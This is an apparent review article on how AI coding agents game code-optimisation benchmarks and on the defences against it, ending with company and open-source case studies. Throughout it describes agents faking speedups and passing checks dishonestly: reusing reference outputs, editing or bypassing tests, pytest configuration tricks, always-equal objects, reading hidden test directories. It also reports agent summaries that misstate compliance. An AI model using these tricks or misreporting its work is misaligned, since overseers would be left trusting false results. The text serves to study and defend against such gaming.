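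A program can also move work to a phase that the harness doesn't time. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics simulations, lets a submission reserve memory before the computation starts. An automatic check rejects submissions that also copy data or launch kernels in that phase.

Some programs behave differently when they detect that they are being timed. A Python function can look up which function called it, and SWE-fficiency's detector searches for code that uses this to run one version in the timing loop and another in the correctness test. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler example. PyTorch modules have a training mode, which is on by default, and one model's code skipped the real computation in that mode. The paper's harness now runs every candidate in both modes. A more general defence is to check the outputs of the timed runs themselves, so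 that there is no separate correctness run for the program to recognise.

One of the 18 flagged patches in Deng and colleagues' experiment delayed the work being timed. The workload repeatedly rotated a shape in matplotlib, a plotting library, but never used the result. The agent's version only recorded the angle and put off calculating the rotated coordinates. This is a legitimate technique, and it saves time when the result is never needed, but someone who draws the shape still has to wait for the calculation. If the workload had used the result before the clock stopped, the timing would have included that wait.

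### Right answers without the work

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the set of GPU tasks, describes a kernel that did nothing yet appeared correct. The harness ran the reference implementation first, then read the new kernel's output from the same region of memory, which still held the reference's answer. Overwriting that memory before the new kernel runs would expose the empty kernel.

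In the other three common exploits on the lab's list, the model uses the stream trick, calls an existing library, or writes a kernel and never uses it.

Simple rules against unused kernels are easy to get around. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, an earlier model called AutoTriton was rewarded in training only if its code contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel. The model learned to include the marker but sometimes did not call the kernel. About 10% of its outputs on KernelBench's easiest level still involved some kind of hack.

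*KernelGenBench* (2026) checks whether a kernel does useful work by running the program twice, the second time with the kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the outputs are identical, the original kernel did no useful work. This catches a kernel that the program never calls or whose result it ignores. It would probably miss one of the six hacks listed in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), in which existing code computes the answer and the new kernel only passes it on. Replacing that kernel changes the output even though it did none of the calculation.

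Some tasks can be solved correctly without the computation they are meant to test. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 KernelBench tasks for various flaws. Some had the same answer for every input, as with the average of a softmax. Softmax turns a row of $n$ numbers into fractions that add up to 1, so their average is always $1/n$. Returning that constant is a correct simplification, but the timing then doesn't measure how well the agent can speed up softmax.

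A harness can look for tasks that can be passed without using the input by submitting an answer that ignores it. *HPCAgent-Bench* reports that such answers passed on 18 of the tasks it adopted from other collections, before its developers repaired the inputs. Such answers still pass the check on 14 KernelBench problems in a later version, KernelBench-Verified.

Outside GPU code, the Jitskit store that recomputed values from a seed also gave right answers without doing the job.

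### Changed tests and build products

An agent can edit the test files if it has write access to them. One of the 18 flagged patches changed NumPy test files that SWE-fficiency uses for scoring. An agent can also change how a benchmark calls the program, as Luu's agent did with FRE.

An agent can defeat protected tests if the test runner also loads files that the agent added. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines this weakness in a harness built on pytest, a common test runner for Python. A submission can include a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. It can also end the program early, or return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A stricter evaluator blocks all three by loading only the solution and its helper files in a separate process, calling the function directly, and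 comparing its answers with the expected ones as text.

The harness can also undo an agent's edits to the tests. When it grades the coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026), the harness discards any changes to files in the hidden test patch and installs its own versions, so weakening those tests doesn't affect the agent's score. Attempts are still worth recording, because an agent that edits tests may also be using other ways to game the benchmark.

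When the program is compiled, an agent can also replace the file that the build is supposed to produce. The safest arrangement is for the harness to copy only the agent's source code into a clean directory and build everything there, using the harness's own build script and benchmark.

### A 493× speedup in PERFOPT-Bench

Cui and colleagues found several of these tricks in May 2026, when they tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks in C. The agents never saw the final correctness tests. After the first round, a few speedups were far too large to be plausible, and an expert inspected the code and the record of the agent's actions and found seven shortcuts. The table shows the three with a recorded raw speedup.

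| Agent and model | Program | Shortcut | Raw speedup | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Solver for sparse equations | Produced the expected answers | 492.8× | 13.1× |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | SQLite database | Bypassed the intended work | 107.9× | 1.2× |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Climate model | Replaced a build product | 110× | Discarded |

The final results come from a new evaluation under stricter rules. The 13.1× speedup suggests that the agent could find a large legitimate gain once the rules blocked the shortcut, but it doesn't mean that the original solver was really 13 times faster. SQLite had little room for improvement, and no combination did better than 1.28×.

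In one case, the agent worked out how the validator tested the program and rewrote the program to suit that procedure, without changing the final test code. Under the stricter rules, the build had to compile the original benchmark as a separate unit, and programs could not intercept timing functions or hard-code results. The rules also included a warning that the final evaluation might use a different benchmark.

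Six of the seven shortcuts came from GPT-5.5 and the other from Kimi-K2.6. Seven out of 84 combinations of agent and task isn't a reliable rate, because the audit covered only suspicious results, a single expert reviewed them, and each agent tried each task once. A shortcut that produced a believable 3× speedup could easily have escaped notice.

### Speeds that the hardware can't reach

Some false speedups are physically impossible, and KernelBench v0.1 includes a simple way to recognise them. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, so

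$$\text{shortest possible time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right)$$

The lab's example multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. A measured time below 0.14 milliseconds means that something is wrong, and even a time close to it is worth checking, because real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly.

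This check takes almost no compute, but it misses false speedups that stay within the limit. If the original kernel takes ten times the shortest possible time, a trick that makes it look five times faster would still pass.

The lab also repaired the tasks. Dozens had finished in microseconds, so the timings mostly reflected the time taken to start a kernel. The lab enlarged those tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. It also made some neural networks take their memory of earlier steps as an explicit input, so that no hidden state carries over between calls, and added random inputs from a wider range of distributions. It warns that new exploits keep appearing as it fixes the old ones, and recommends that people read the code behind any high score.

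### Filtering entries in a live competition

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a filter for competitions in which people and coding agents submit GPU kernels. The evaluation code is public, so entrants can study it for weaknesses. KernelGuard combines rules written by experts, a check against hardware limits, and an AI judge that can use tools to investigate an entry. When the judge flags a new trick with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule, which costs less to run and is easier to inspect.

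Over 32 days and three competitions, the share of hacked entries fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. These figures come from large-scale real use rather than a controlled experiment, so the entrants or tasks may also have changed between the two periods. The counts also leave out any hacks that nobody recognised.

### Hidden tests and read-only tests

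Hiding the tests or making them read-only should make gaming harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried both measures on existing coding tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the written description, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 isn't prime. They told the agents to follow the description, so any pass was a cheat. On tasks based on bugs in real projects, GPT-5 with full access to the tests passed 76% of those with one wrong expected result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests.

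Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks because the agents lost useful information. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop other methods, such as writing special code for the tested input. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests could both pass.

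The agents also cheated more when they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. Averaged over the models, this raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%. An optimisation loop gives an agent far more feedback. But these cheating rates don't apply directly to optimisation, because an agent that optimises code can always pass the tests honestly by keeping the original program. The models tested are also more than a year old.

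Newer results show that hidden tests must be stored where agents cannot access them. In one setting of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), agents could open a directory containing held-out tests and solutions, and they used these files in 23% to 48% of runs, depending on the model. When the instructions forbade reading the directory's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and the test script, reasoning that running a file might not count as reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the grader's input file.

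An optimising agent needs tests it can read and run, because it uses the failures to repair its code. A project can give the agent a read-only set of tests and keep a second set on a machine it can't access.

### The defences in order of cost

Prices vary between projects, but the order is roughly as follows.

| Defence | Extra cost | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the tests, benchmark and build script before each measurement | Almost none, apart from a clean build | Tricks inside the program itself |
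| Reject results that beat the hardware limit | One calculation per workload | False speedups within the limit |
| Time the first run only, or use new inputs for each run | More noise, or more runs of the old program | Work hidden from the timer |
| Check the timed outputs in a separate process, after all work has finished | Some engineering, and slower measurements | Answers the program can produce without the intended work |
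| Search the code for known tricks | Someone has to keep the rules up to date | New tricks |
| Ask an AI judge several times | Several model calls per change | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
| Have an expert read the code and the agent's record | Possibly hours per change | Tricks that the expert doesn't recognise |

Developers can also attack their own harness before the agent starts. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, one model looks for exploits and another repairs the checks. In a test on KernelBench, a third model gets a description of one of 15 published exploits and tries to build a working version. It succeeds if the harness reports a speedup above 12× and the correctness check passes.

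The quick checks can run on every attempt, and the slower ones only on changes the loop is about to keep. In NVIDIA's AVO run, for example, an AI judge would have had only the 40 kept versions to read. Leaving the judge until the end of the run would be a mistake, because versions without the trick would have to beat a false record, and later versions would start from code that contains it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) found enough of this "inherited gaming" to count it separately from new exploits.

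## Instructions, reviewers, AI judges and proofs as other guards

The defences described so far run the program or protect the harness that runs it. A project can also tell the agent how to behave, have a person or another model read its changes, or require a proof that the new code does the same as the old. If one of these caught slow and wrong code more reliably, tests and benchmarks would not be the main guards.

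### Rules that agents follow to the letter

Instructions take almost no effort to add. Opus was told not to build configuration values into its sumcheck kernel. It complied by having the kernel read the number of tables at run time, but the kernel then branched on that number. Gallego concludes that a rule about the form of code favours programs that have the required form but still do what the rule was meant to prevent.

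A broader ban on such branches wouldn't solve the problem. It would have ruled out GPT-5.5's hashing kernel, whose branches were all well tuned, and allowed the carry-less multiplication kernel, which had no new branch but ran at 0.34× the original speed.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found the same literal obedience in ordinary coding tasks. They gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one function had to ignore case and punctuation when recognising palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half of the runs, they added that a human auditor would review every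 file change. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its solution to pass the contradictory test.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs with edited tests | Cheating without auditor notice | Cheating with auditor notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 9 | 67% | 63% |
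| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 18 | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 0 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 0 | 97% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In 440 of the 467 runs with cheating, the agent left the test file alone, as instructed, and rewrote its solution to pass the bad test.

After a short addition to the prompt, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs, not even Gemini, which had cheated every time before. Under the added instructions, the specification took priority, the agent was to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. The original prompt had set two goals that no program could meet together, so much of the cheating may have come from doubt about which one mattered. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found reward hacking far more common on ambiguous problems, though it included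 only nine of them.

An optimisation loop is a harder case, because the agent can always try for a higher score. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loop in which agents improved a statistical prediction program. The data contained planted shortcuts. In one task, measurements from the same source, such as a device, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. A program could score well on the public test data by looking up each source's average, but this didn't help with the new sources in the hidden data.

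Adding a rule against such shortcuts reduced reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain the different results. But Ozer and Nti's addition removed the incentive to cheat by letting an agent succeed even if it left a test failing, whereas a rule against overfitting still leaves a reward for a higher score. A prompt for an optimising agent could reduce that incentive by stating that the reference implementation is right wherever its output differs from the optimised version's, and that "no safe speedup found" is an acceptable result. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt on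 optimisation tasks.

Choosing a model with no record of cheating isn't a safe substitute either. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's tasks never cheated, but an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate of reward hacking in Prasad and colleagues' study, at 76.1%.

### Telling the agent that someone will check

Luu's agent did better after it was told about a held-out set, but no controlled experiment seems to have repeated this for code optimisation. The nearest comparison is Ozer and Nti's auditor notice, which helped a great deal with Kimi K3, somewhat with GPT-5.6 Sol and hardly at all with the other three models that cheated. In their planned analysis, which pooled the first five models, the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses.

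The auditor notice only makes detection seem more likely. Mentioning a held-out set does this too, but it also makes the goal clearer because it implies that the user wants speed on inputs outside the benchmark. The message shouldn't describe those inputs, since Gallego's models wrote branches for held-out values they had read about.

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends setting clear rules in prompts and closing loopholes in the task, and warns that no single fix suits every benchmark. This advice seems right for optimisation too. An instruction may make bad changes rarer, but a harness can't use it to decide whether to keep a particular change.

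### Slowness and wrong constants are hard to see

A person reading a change can immediately spot a table of ten benchmark dates and ask whether users depend on behaviour that no test covers. People also found the missing values in Jitskit's store and the shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench, but only after an implausibly large speedup prompted them to look.

The carry-less multiplication kernel shows why slowness is hard to spot by reading the code. Opus used a standard method to save work, but it made the kernel slower. To predict this, a reader would have to work out how many copies of the routine the compiler puts into each thread and whether they all fit in the registers. Gemini used another standard method, which caused no slowdown. An expert might suspect the problem but would have to time the kernel to confirm it.

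Models aren't good at predicting speed from code either. *SWE-Opt* (2026) gave models a single attempt to write patches that would speed up real projects. Most of the patches that kept the code correct had no effect on speed beyond timing noise. In one setting, GPT-5.2's patches slowed the code down overall, with a speedup of 0.69×.

Rare wrong answers can be just as hard to spot. The constant in Gemini's lookup kernel should have been 9,162,596,893, but Gemini wrote 9,162,596,898. In base 16, which programmers often use for such constants, the correct value is 22222221D and the wrong one is 222222222, so the wrong one looks tidier. A reviewer would have to redo the division to find the mistake.

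A busy reviewer can't rely on the agent's own summary to disclose cheating. In Ozer and Nti's study, only 142 of the 467 reports on runs with cheating clearly explained the conflict, and 101 stated or implied that the code followed the specification. The agents acknowledged the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these runs, so reading the reasoning would help. But a reviewer won't find a problem there that the model hasn't noticed. For example, Opus never mentioned in its reasoning the configuration in which its multiplication kernel was slow.

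Luu points out that a person can generate in seconds something that takes others minutes or hours to understand. He used to check most performance claims he came across in some detail. There are now so many that he generally assumes a claim is false in spirit unless he has a reason to believe it.

### AI judges work best with measurements

An AI judge can read far more changes than a person can, but few studies have measured how often such judges are wrong about optimised code. Ye and colleagues cite a 33.8% false-acceptance rate for T-LLM, a system that combines an AI judge with a bounded model checker, which examines a program's possible executions up to a fixed length. If this means that about a third of faulty changes get through, and each verdict is independent, the chance that at least one of five faulty changes gets through is

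$$1 - (1 - 0.338)^5 \approx 0.87$$

An error rate that seems tolerable for one review can therefore be a serious weakness in a loop. Real verdicts aren't independent, since a judge may consistently catch one trick and miss another. But an agent that keeps trying may then settle on the one the judge misses.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) compared an AI judge's verdicts on bug fixes with those of human engineers. The judge rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones, so about 87% of its rejections were right. This figure leaves out the unacceptable patches the judge accepted, which matter more when deciding which patches to accept.

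Other studies report good agreement between judges, but those judges were given measurements. Prasad and colleagues' two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of runs after seeing each program's score on the hidden data. Gallego's two AI graders agreed on whether a kernel was gamed or harmless in 18 of 21 cases, knowing how fast each kernel had run on the held-out configuration. In both studies, the judges mainly had to explain a gap that held-out scores had already revealed. HackDetector, the voting judge for GSO, has no published error rate. When Luu had models analyse performance claims, their conclusions correlated with his own but were "often quite wrong".

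AI judges are still useful for recognising known tricks and sorting failures by cause, but the evidence doesn't support using them in place of a held-out timing.

### A faster function with a proof attached

Ye and colleagues replaced correctness tests with proofs. They worked in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The process goes like this:

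1. The agent gets a working function written in Lean.
2. It writes a faster function and a proof that the two give the same result on every input.
3. Lean checks the proof. If a step fails, the error shows what is still missing, and the agent revises the proof or the function.
4. A separate checker puts the submission into a clean copy of the project. It rejects the submission if the agent has changed the original function, added an unproved assumption, or arranged for the compiled program to run different code from the code in the proof.
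5. The harness times the new function against the old one.

Nobody has to write a specification, because the old function serves as one. The agent gains nothing by memorising answers to test inputs, since a function that is right only on those inputs has no valid proof. However, the process can reject a good optimisation if the agent can't prove that the new function is correct.

### From a billion branches to a table

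One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A subsequence keeps some of the numbers in their original order. In the list 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, the longest increasing subsequence has three numbers, such as 1, 2, 5.

The original function tries both taking and skipping each number, but it can take a number only if it is larger than the last one taken. On an increasing list of $n$ numbers, this produces $2^n$ branches, or about a billion for 30 numbers.

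The agent's version works from the end of the list and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each number. In the example, it records 1 for the 4, 1 for the 5, 2 for the 2, 3 for the 1 and 2 for the 3. The largest entry is the answer. For 30 numbers, this takes fewer than 500 lookups. On the test inputs, the agent's version was about 4,468 times faster.

The proof has to connect two quite different calculations. Let $h(L, p)$ be the original function's answer when the list $L$ remains and $p$ was the last number taken. If the remaining list is a number $x$ followed by $L$, then

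$$h(x{:}L,\ p) = \begin{cases} \max\big(1 + h(L, x),\ h(L, p)\big) & \text{if } p < x \\ h(L, p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first case compares taking $x$ with skipping it. In the second case, $x$ is too small to take. Now let $q(L, p)$ be the largest table entry for any number in $L$ that is greater than $p$. The entry for $x$ is $1 + q(L, x)$, so

$$q(x{:}L,\ p) = \begin{cases} \max\big(1 + q(L, x),\ q(L, p)\big) & \text{if } p < x \\ q(L, p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

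Both functions give 0 for an empty list. If they agree on $L$ for every $p$, these equations show that they also agree on $x$ followed by $L$, so they agree on every list. The agent had to prove that they agree for every $p$ at once, because the first case uses the result for $L$ with two different values, $x$ and $p$. The new version is faster because it calculates each $1 + q(L, x)$ once and stores it.

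If the agent had mistakenly written $p \leq x$, the list 2, 2 would give 2 instead of 1. A test suite without repeated numbers would miss the mistake, but the proof would fail at the case $p = x$.

### Fast paths that are always right

A proof can also cover a fast path that handles only some inputs. Let $f$ be the original function, $g$ the fast one and $P$ a condition that the program can check. The agent proves that $g(x) = f(x)$ whenever $P(x)$ holds, then builds this replacement:

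$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } P(x) \text{ holds} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The replacement equals $f$ on every input, because it uses $g$ only where $g$ agrees with $f$. If the program's callers guarantee $P$, the agent can leave out the check and use $g$ alone. An agent could use this method to specialise a store safely for whole-number keys.

One of the agents' rewrites gave a power-of-ten function a fast path for an exponent of zero. The new function was 9.29× faster on a benchmark whose inputs included zero. The proof guarantees the right answer for every exponent, but users get the speedup only if their programs often call the function with zero.

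### What the proved rewrites gained

Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions, with proofs, of 156 of 189 standalone functions. Of these, 85 sped up by at most 1.25×. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292×, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula for the total. Another function, which finds the element that fills more than half of a list, became 3.74× faster because the new version stops as soon as one element's count passes half. The agent proved that no second element could also pass half.

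In 17 real programs, the agents proved 92 rewrites, and all 92 functions became faster. The average speedup was 1.864× per function and 1.120× per application, roughly what one would expect if the rewritten functions had taken 23% of the running time. The agents chose which functions to rewrite by reading the code, and Ye and colleagues suggest comparing this with choosing them from a profile.

### Getting real programs into Lean

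Few real applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues first had to translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. In their system, Aqueduct, three agents each translate the program, using different strategies. Three more agents then design tests, partly by looking for inputs on which the translations disagree. A fixed program picks the translation that agrees best with the original, and repair agents fix the remaining failures while the test set keeps growing.

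Aqueduct's ports of 40 programs passed 87.68% of the 18,642 hidden tests that the original programs passed. A single agent working without the system passed 68.17%. The best of the three strategies alone passed 72.96%, so much of the gain came from having several ports to choose from. The file archiver 7zip was much harder to port, and its port passed only 62.74% of its tests.

The proofs compare the faster version with the port, not with the original program. If the port has lost a rare option or error message, the faster version will lack it too. Only tests check the port against the original, and these were far from complete. When Ye and colleagues planted 190 faults in the original programs, the tests Aqueduct generated caught 101. Some of the others may never have affected the programs' output.

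The ports were also slow. After optimisation, the applications ran on average at 0.148× the speed of the originals, so they took nearly seven times as long. The ports were faster than the originals in only three of 51 application tests.

The method doesn't cover side effects, so agents can't use it to speed up functions that read files. It requires exact equality, so they can't use it to add floating-point numbers in a different order, a common optimisation in numerical code. The method also relies on Lean's compiler to translate the proved function correctly.

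Ye and colleagues suggest a shorter route for some Rust code. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates part of the Rust language into Lean functions. An agent could prove that the translations of the old and new code are equal, and the project could then run the Rust version at full speed instead of the slow port. The guarantee would still depend on the translation being right.

### Proofs for GPU kernels

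Martínez and Sorensen avoid slow ports by having agents write GPU kernels in Kuiper, which translates them to CUDA. In Kuiper, a thread needs permission for each piece of memory it uses. In a simple matrix multiplication, every thread may read the inputs, but only one thread may write to each output cell, so threads can't overwrite each other's results. Coding agents wrote nearly all the proved solutions to the 100 tasks on KernelBench's easiest level.

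For comparison, Martínez and Sorensen cite ProofWright, which adds proofs to existing CUDA kernels. It proved that 74% of the kernels on the same level use memory safely and have no conflicts between threads, but that only 14% give the right answers. Writing the code and the proof together may be easier than proving finished code, though Kuiper and ProofWright don't prove exactly the same things. Some of Kuiper's proofs set no limit on rounding errors, so a project still has to test whether the output is accurate enough.

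### Proofs and timings catch different faults

The table applies four guards to faults from earlier sections. It assumes that a proof is practical and that the held-out cases include the affected inputs. The entries are judgements, not experimental results.

| Fault | Reading the code | Proof of equality | Held-out correctness test | Held-out timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date parser's table of ten dates | Likely | No | No | Yes |
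| Date parser's handling of dots | Possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus's fast path for two tables | Likely | No | No | Yes |
| Opus's slow multiplication routine | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini's wrong constant | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | No |

A proof catches the same faults as a well-chosen correctness test without anyone having to choose the right input, so it could replace most correctness tests for self-contained functions in a language that supports such proofs. Tests remain the practical way to check the behaviour of everything else, including most of an ordinary application.

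None of these guards can replace timing the code. Of the 16 kernels in Gallego's study that failed on the held-out configuration, 14 gave the right answers there, so requiring a proof of correctness might have stopped only two. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) found that correct bug fixes vary widely in running time, and that ranking models by the speed of their fixes nearly reverses their ranking by the number of bugs fixed.

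Lean can also be used to prove a limit on the number of steps an algorithm takes, but an algorithm with a better limit can still be slower in practice. Ye and colleagues' timings showed, as their proofs could not, that the program was no faster in four of the 51 application tests, even though every function the agents had rewritten was faster on its own.

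## Use in companies and open-source projects

A company that runs its own service can time the program while real people use it, which no benchmark suite can do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how they combine these measurements with agents that write the changes. Open-source maintainers seldom have such measurements, and often must judge a change mostly by the description and tests in its pull request.

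### Two weeks on claude.ai

In August 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks speeding up claude.ai, the website for using its Claude models, and the matching desktop app. The team worked from a single Slack channel with an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 5.5 (Wang, Attard and G., 2026, *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*). The model looked for bottlenecks, built benchmarks, wrote changes and monitored every deployment. People set the goals, decided on trade-offs and approved every change. The team merged more than 3,000 changes and reported no customer-facing incident or rollback.

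The team first decided what to measure. The model used usage data to identify four user journeys that together make up 95% of user activity: launching the app, starting a conversation, loading an existing one and sending a message. Covering these journeys across the website, the desktop app and several products took thirteen measurements, each timed from the user's action to the result appearing on the screen.

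Field measurements come too slowly to guide every attempt, because the team has to release a change before it can measure the effect. The team also looked for laboratory measurements so that the model could work overnight. An engineer asked about counting the instructions that JavaScript code executes. For plain JavaScript, the model proposed comparing each benchmark's count with a stored baseline, which takes only one run. Instruction counts weren't available inside the browser, so the model suggested counting other work there, such as layout recalculations. Such counts can fall without the program getting faster, but then the field timings won't improve.

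Before the sprint, the team chose about twenty projects, and the model estimated how many milliseconds each would save. The team set its targets by adding up these estimates. It met twelve of the thirteen by the third day, set new ones and asked the model what else it could measure. Woolf's agent had stopped early when its goal was vague, whereas this team kept updating its targets.

### What the 3.1× average covers

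Wang and colleagues compare 13 August with 27 August. Each figure is a 75th percentile, the time within which three quarters of attempts finish.

| Journey | Measurements | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the app | 2 | 1.9× (6,310 to 3,328 ms) | 5.6× (3,085 to 550 ms) |
| Starting a conversation | 3 | 1.5× (416 to 273 ms) | 2.4× (837 to 347 ms) |
| Loading a conversation | 4 | 2.1× (545 to 262 ms) | 3.5× (2,566 to 728 ms) |
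| Sending a message | 4 | 2.2× (140 to 64 ms) | 19× (928 to 48 ms) |

The geometric mean of the thirteen speedups is 3.1× (2.7× without the 19× speedup), and the median is 2.4×. All thirteen times fell, but the slowest quarter of attempts could have become slower without affecting any of these figures.

The 19× speedup applies only to the part of sending a message that happens on the user's device. The user also has to wait for the server and the model, so sending a message doesn't feel 19 times faster, but saving 880 milliseconds is still worthwhile.

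Some of the gains came from moving work outside the timed period. The team put a simple text box directly into the page, so people can start typing while the rest loads. The app also fetches a conversation when the user's pointer moves over it, before the click that starts the timer. Moving work outside the timed period would be cheating in a kernel benchmark, but here it does shorten the user's wait. Fetching early also loads some conversations that nobody opens, and none of the thirteen measurements includes this extra server work.

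This is a company's account of its own product, and it compares two dates without a group of users who kept the old version. Both dates were Thursdays, which rules out differences between weekdays, and changes in traffic are unlikely to explain gains this large. But the comparison can't show how much any one of the 3,000 changes contributed, and many may not have improved speed at all.

The approvals are also hard to judge. More than 3,000 changes in two weeks is over 200 a day, which leaves little time for each unless many people share the work. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic and has also become a primary reviewer, so people may have approved many of the changes after a model had reviewed them. People approving changes this way can stop an obviously bad idea but are unlikely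 to notice a wrong constant.

### One alert at OpenAI

OpenAI described its Performance Factory in November 2026. Anthropic's sprint looked for anything that could be faster, whereas the Performance Factory's first workflow responds when ChatGPT gets slower. OpenAI needs to automate this work partly because coding agents have also sped up its releases, as Spier (2026), in *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*, explains. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns*, gives most of the steps:

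1. Monitoring raises an alert, for example because ChatGPT is taking longer to respond, and a Codex agent opens a task.
2. The agent looks for the cause. It follows a written procedure based on how OpenAI's engineers used to investigate slowdowns by hand, and it can use the profilers and tracing tools they built.
3. An adversarial review challenges the diagnosis, since the first plausible explanation may be wrong.
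4. The agent proposes a fix.
5. An engineer reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge it. No fix ships without this step.
6. After the release, an agent returns to the task and checks whether performance is back to its earlier level.

The last step is a kind of held-out timing, because live traffic supplies the workload. But it happens after the fix has shipped, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to ship.

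The table shows the progress of the cases in a little over three months. Faisal takes the last two figures from the news site VentureBeat.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Investigations | More than 1,700 |
| Root cause identified | More than 600 |
| Fix proposed | About 400 |
| Shipped fixes that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion | About 50 |
| Shipped fixes exactly as Codex wrote them | About 15 |

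Fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes shipped unchanged. Not all the others were bad, since an engineer may have fixed the problem another way first or not reached the proposal yet. But OpenAI says "getting fixes right has been harder than finding the cause". Some of the proposals were more complicated than necessary, and others introduced new problems.

The diagnoses were unreliable too. OpenAI checked 100 of the suggested causes by hand and graded 70% as accurate. These figures don't measure how many wrong diagnoses the adversarial review stopped.

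Anthropic's team merged thousands of changes in two weeks, while OpenAI shipped about 15 unaltered fixes in three months. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. An agent that is free to speed up any code can choose easy targets and drop ideas that don't work, but one responding to an alert has to find a particular cause in a large system.

### Speedup claims in open-source pull requests

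Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people. They took every eligible performance change that an agent had submitted by itself to 2,807 GitHub projects between December 2024 and June 2026, then sampled the same number of human changes from each week. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

This gap doesn't show that the agents' optimisations were worse. The two groups mostly used the same techniques, with memory use and data layout making up a third of the changes in each. Peng and colleagues also did not match the groups by project or by the author's standing in it, and maintainers may trust a colleague more easily than a bot.

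Among pull requests that reported some validation, a benchmark was the main evidence in 46.1% of the agents' and 57.2% of the people's. The agents relied more on reasoning about the code, such as arguing that a new algorithm takes fewer steps. Such reasoning was the main evidence in 51.4% of their pull requests and 39.3% of the people's. If pull requests without any validation are included, a benchmark was the main evidence in about 37% of the agents' and 46% of the people's.

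The gap between agents and people in benchmark use had closed by the end of the study. Benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' validated pull requests in the second quarter of 2025 and in 60.1% a year later, slightly more than the 58.7% for people. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to imitate the look of a benchmark report. The researchers read the pull requests but did not run the code, so they couldn't tell a real measurement from an invented one.

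Even pull requests that included a performance figure rarely included one for the drawbacks. Of the 96 caching and buffering changes with a reported speed gain, only 17 also had a reported increase in memory use. A program can accumulate many caches this way, each of which appears to have no drawback.

### Running the claims again

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the code. They identified 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 projects. Maintainers had merged 57% of the closed fixes and had given no reason for 61% of the rejections.

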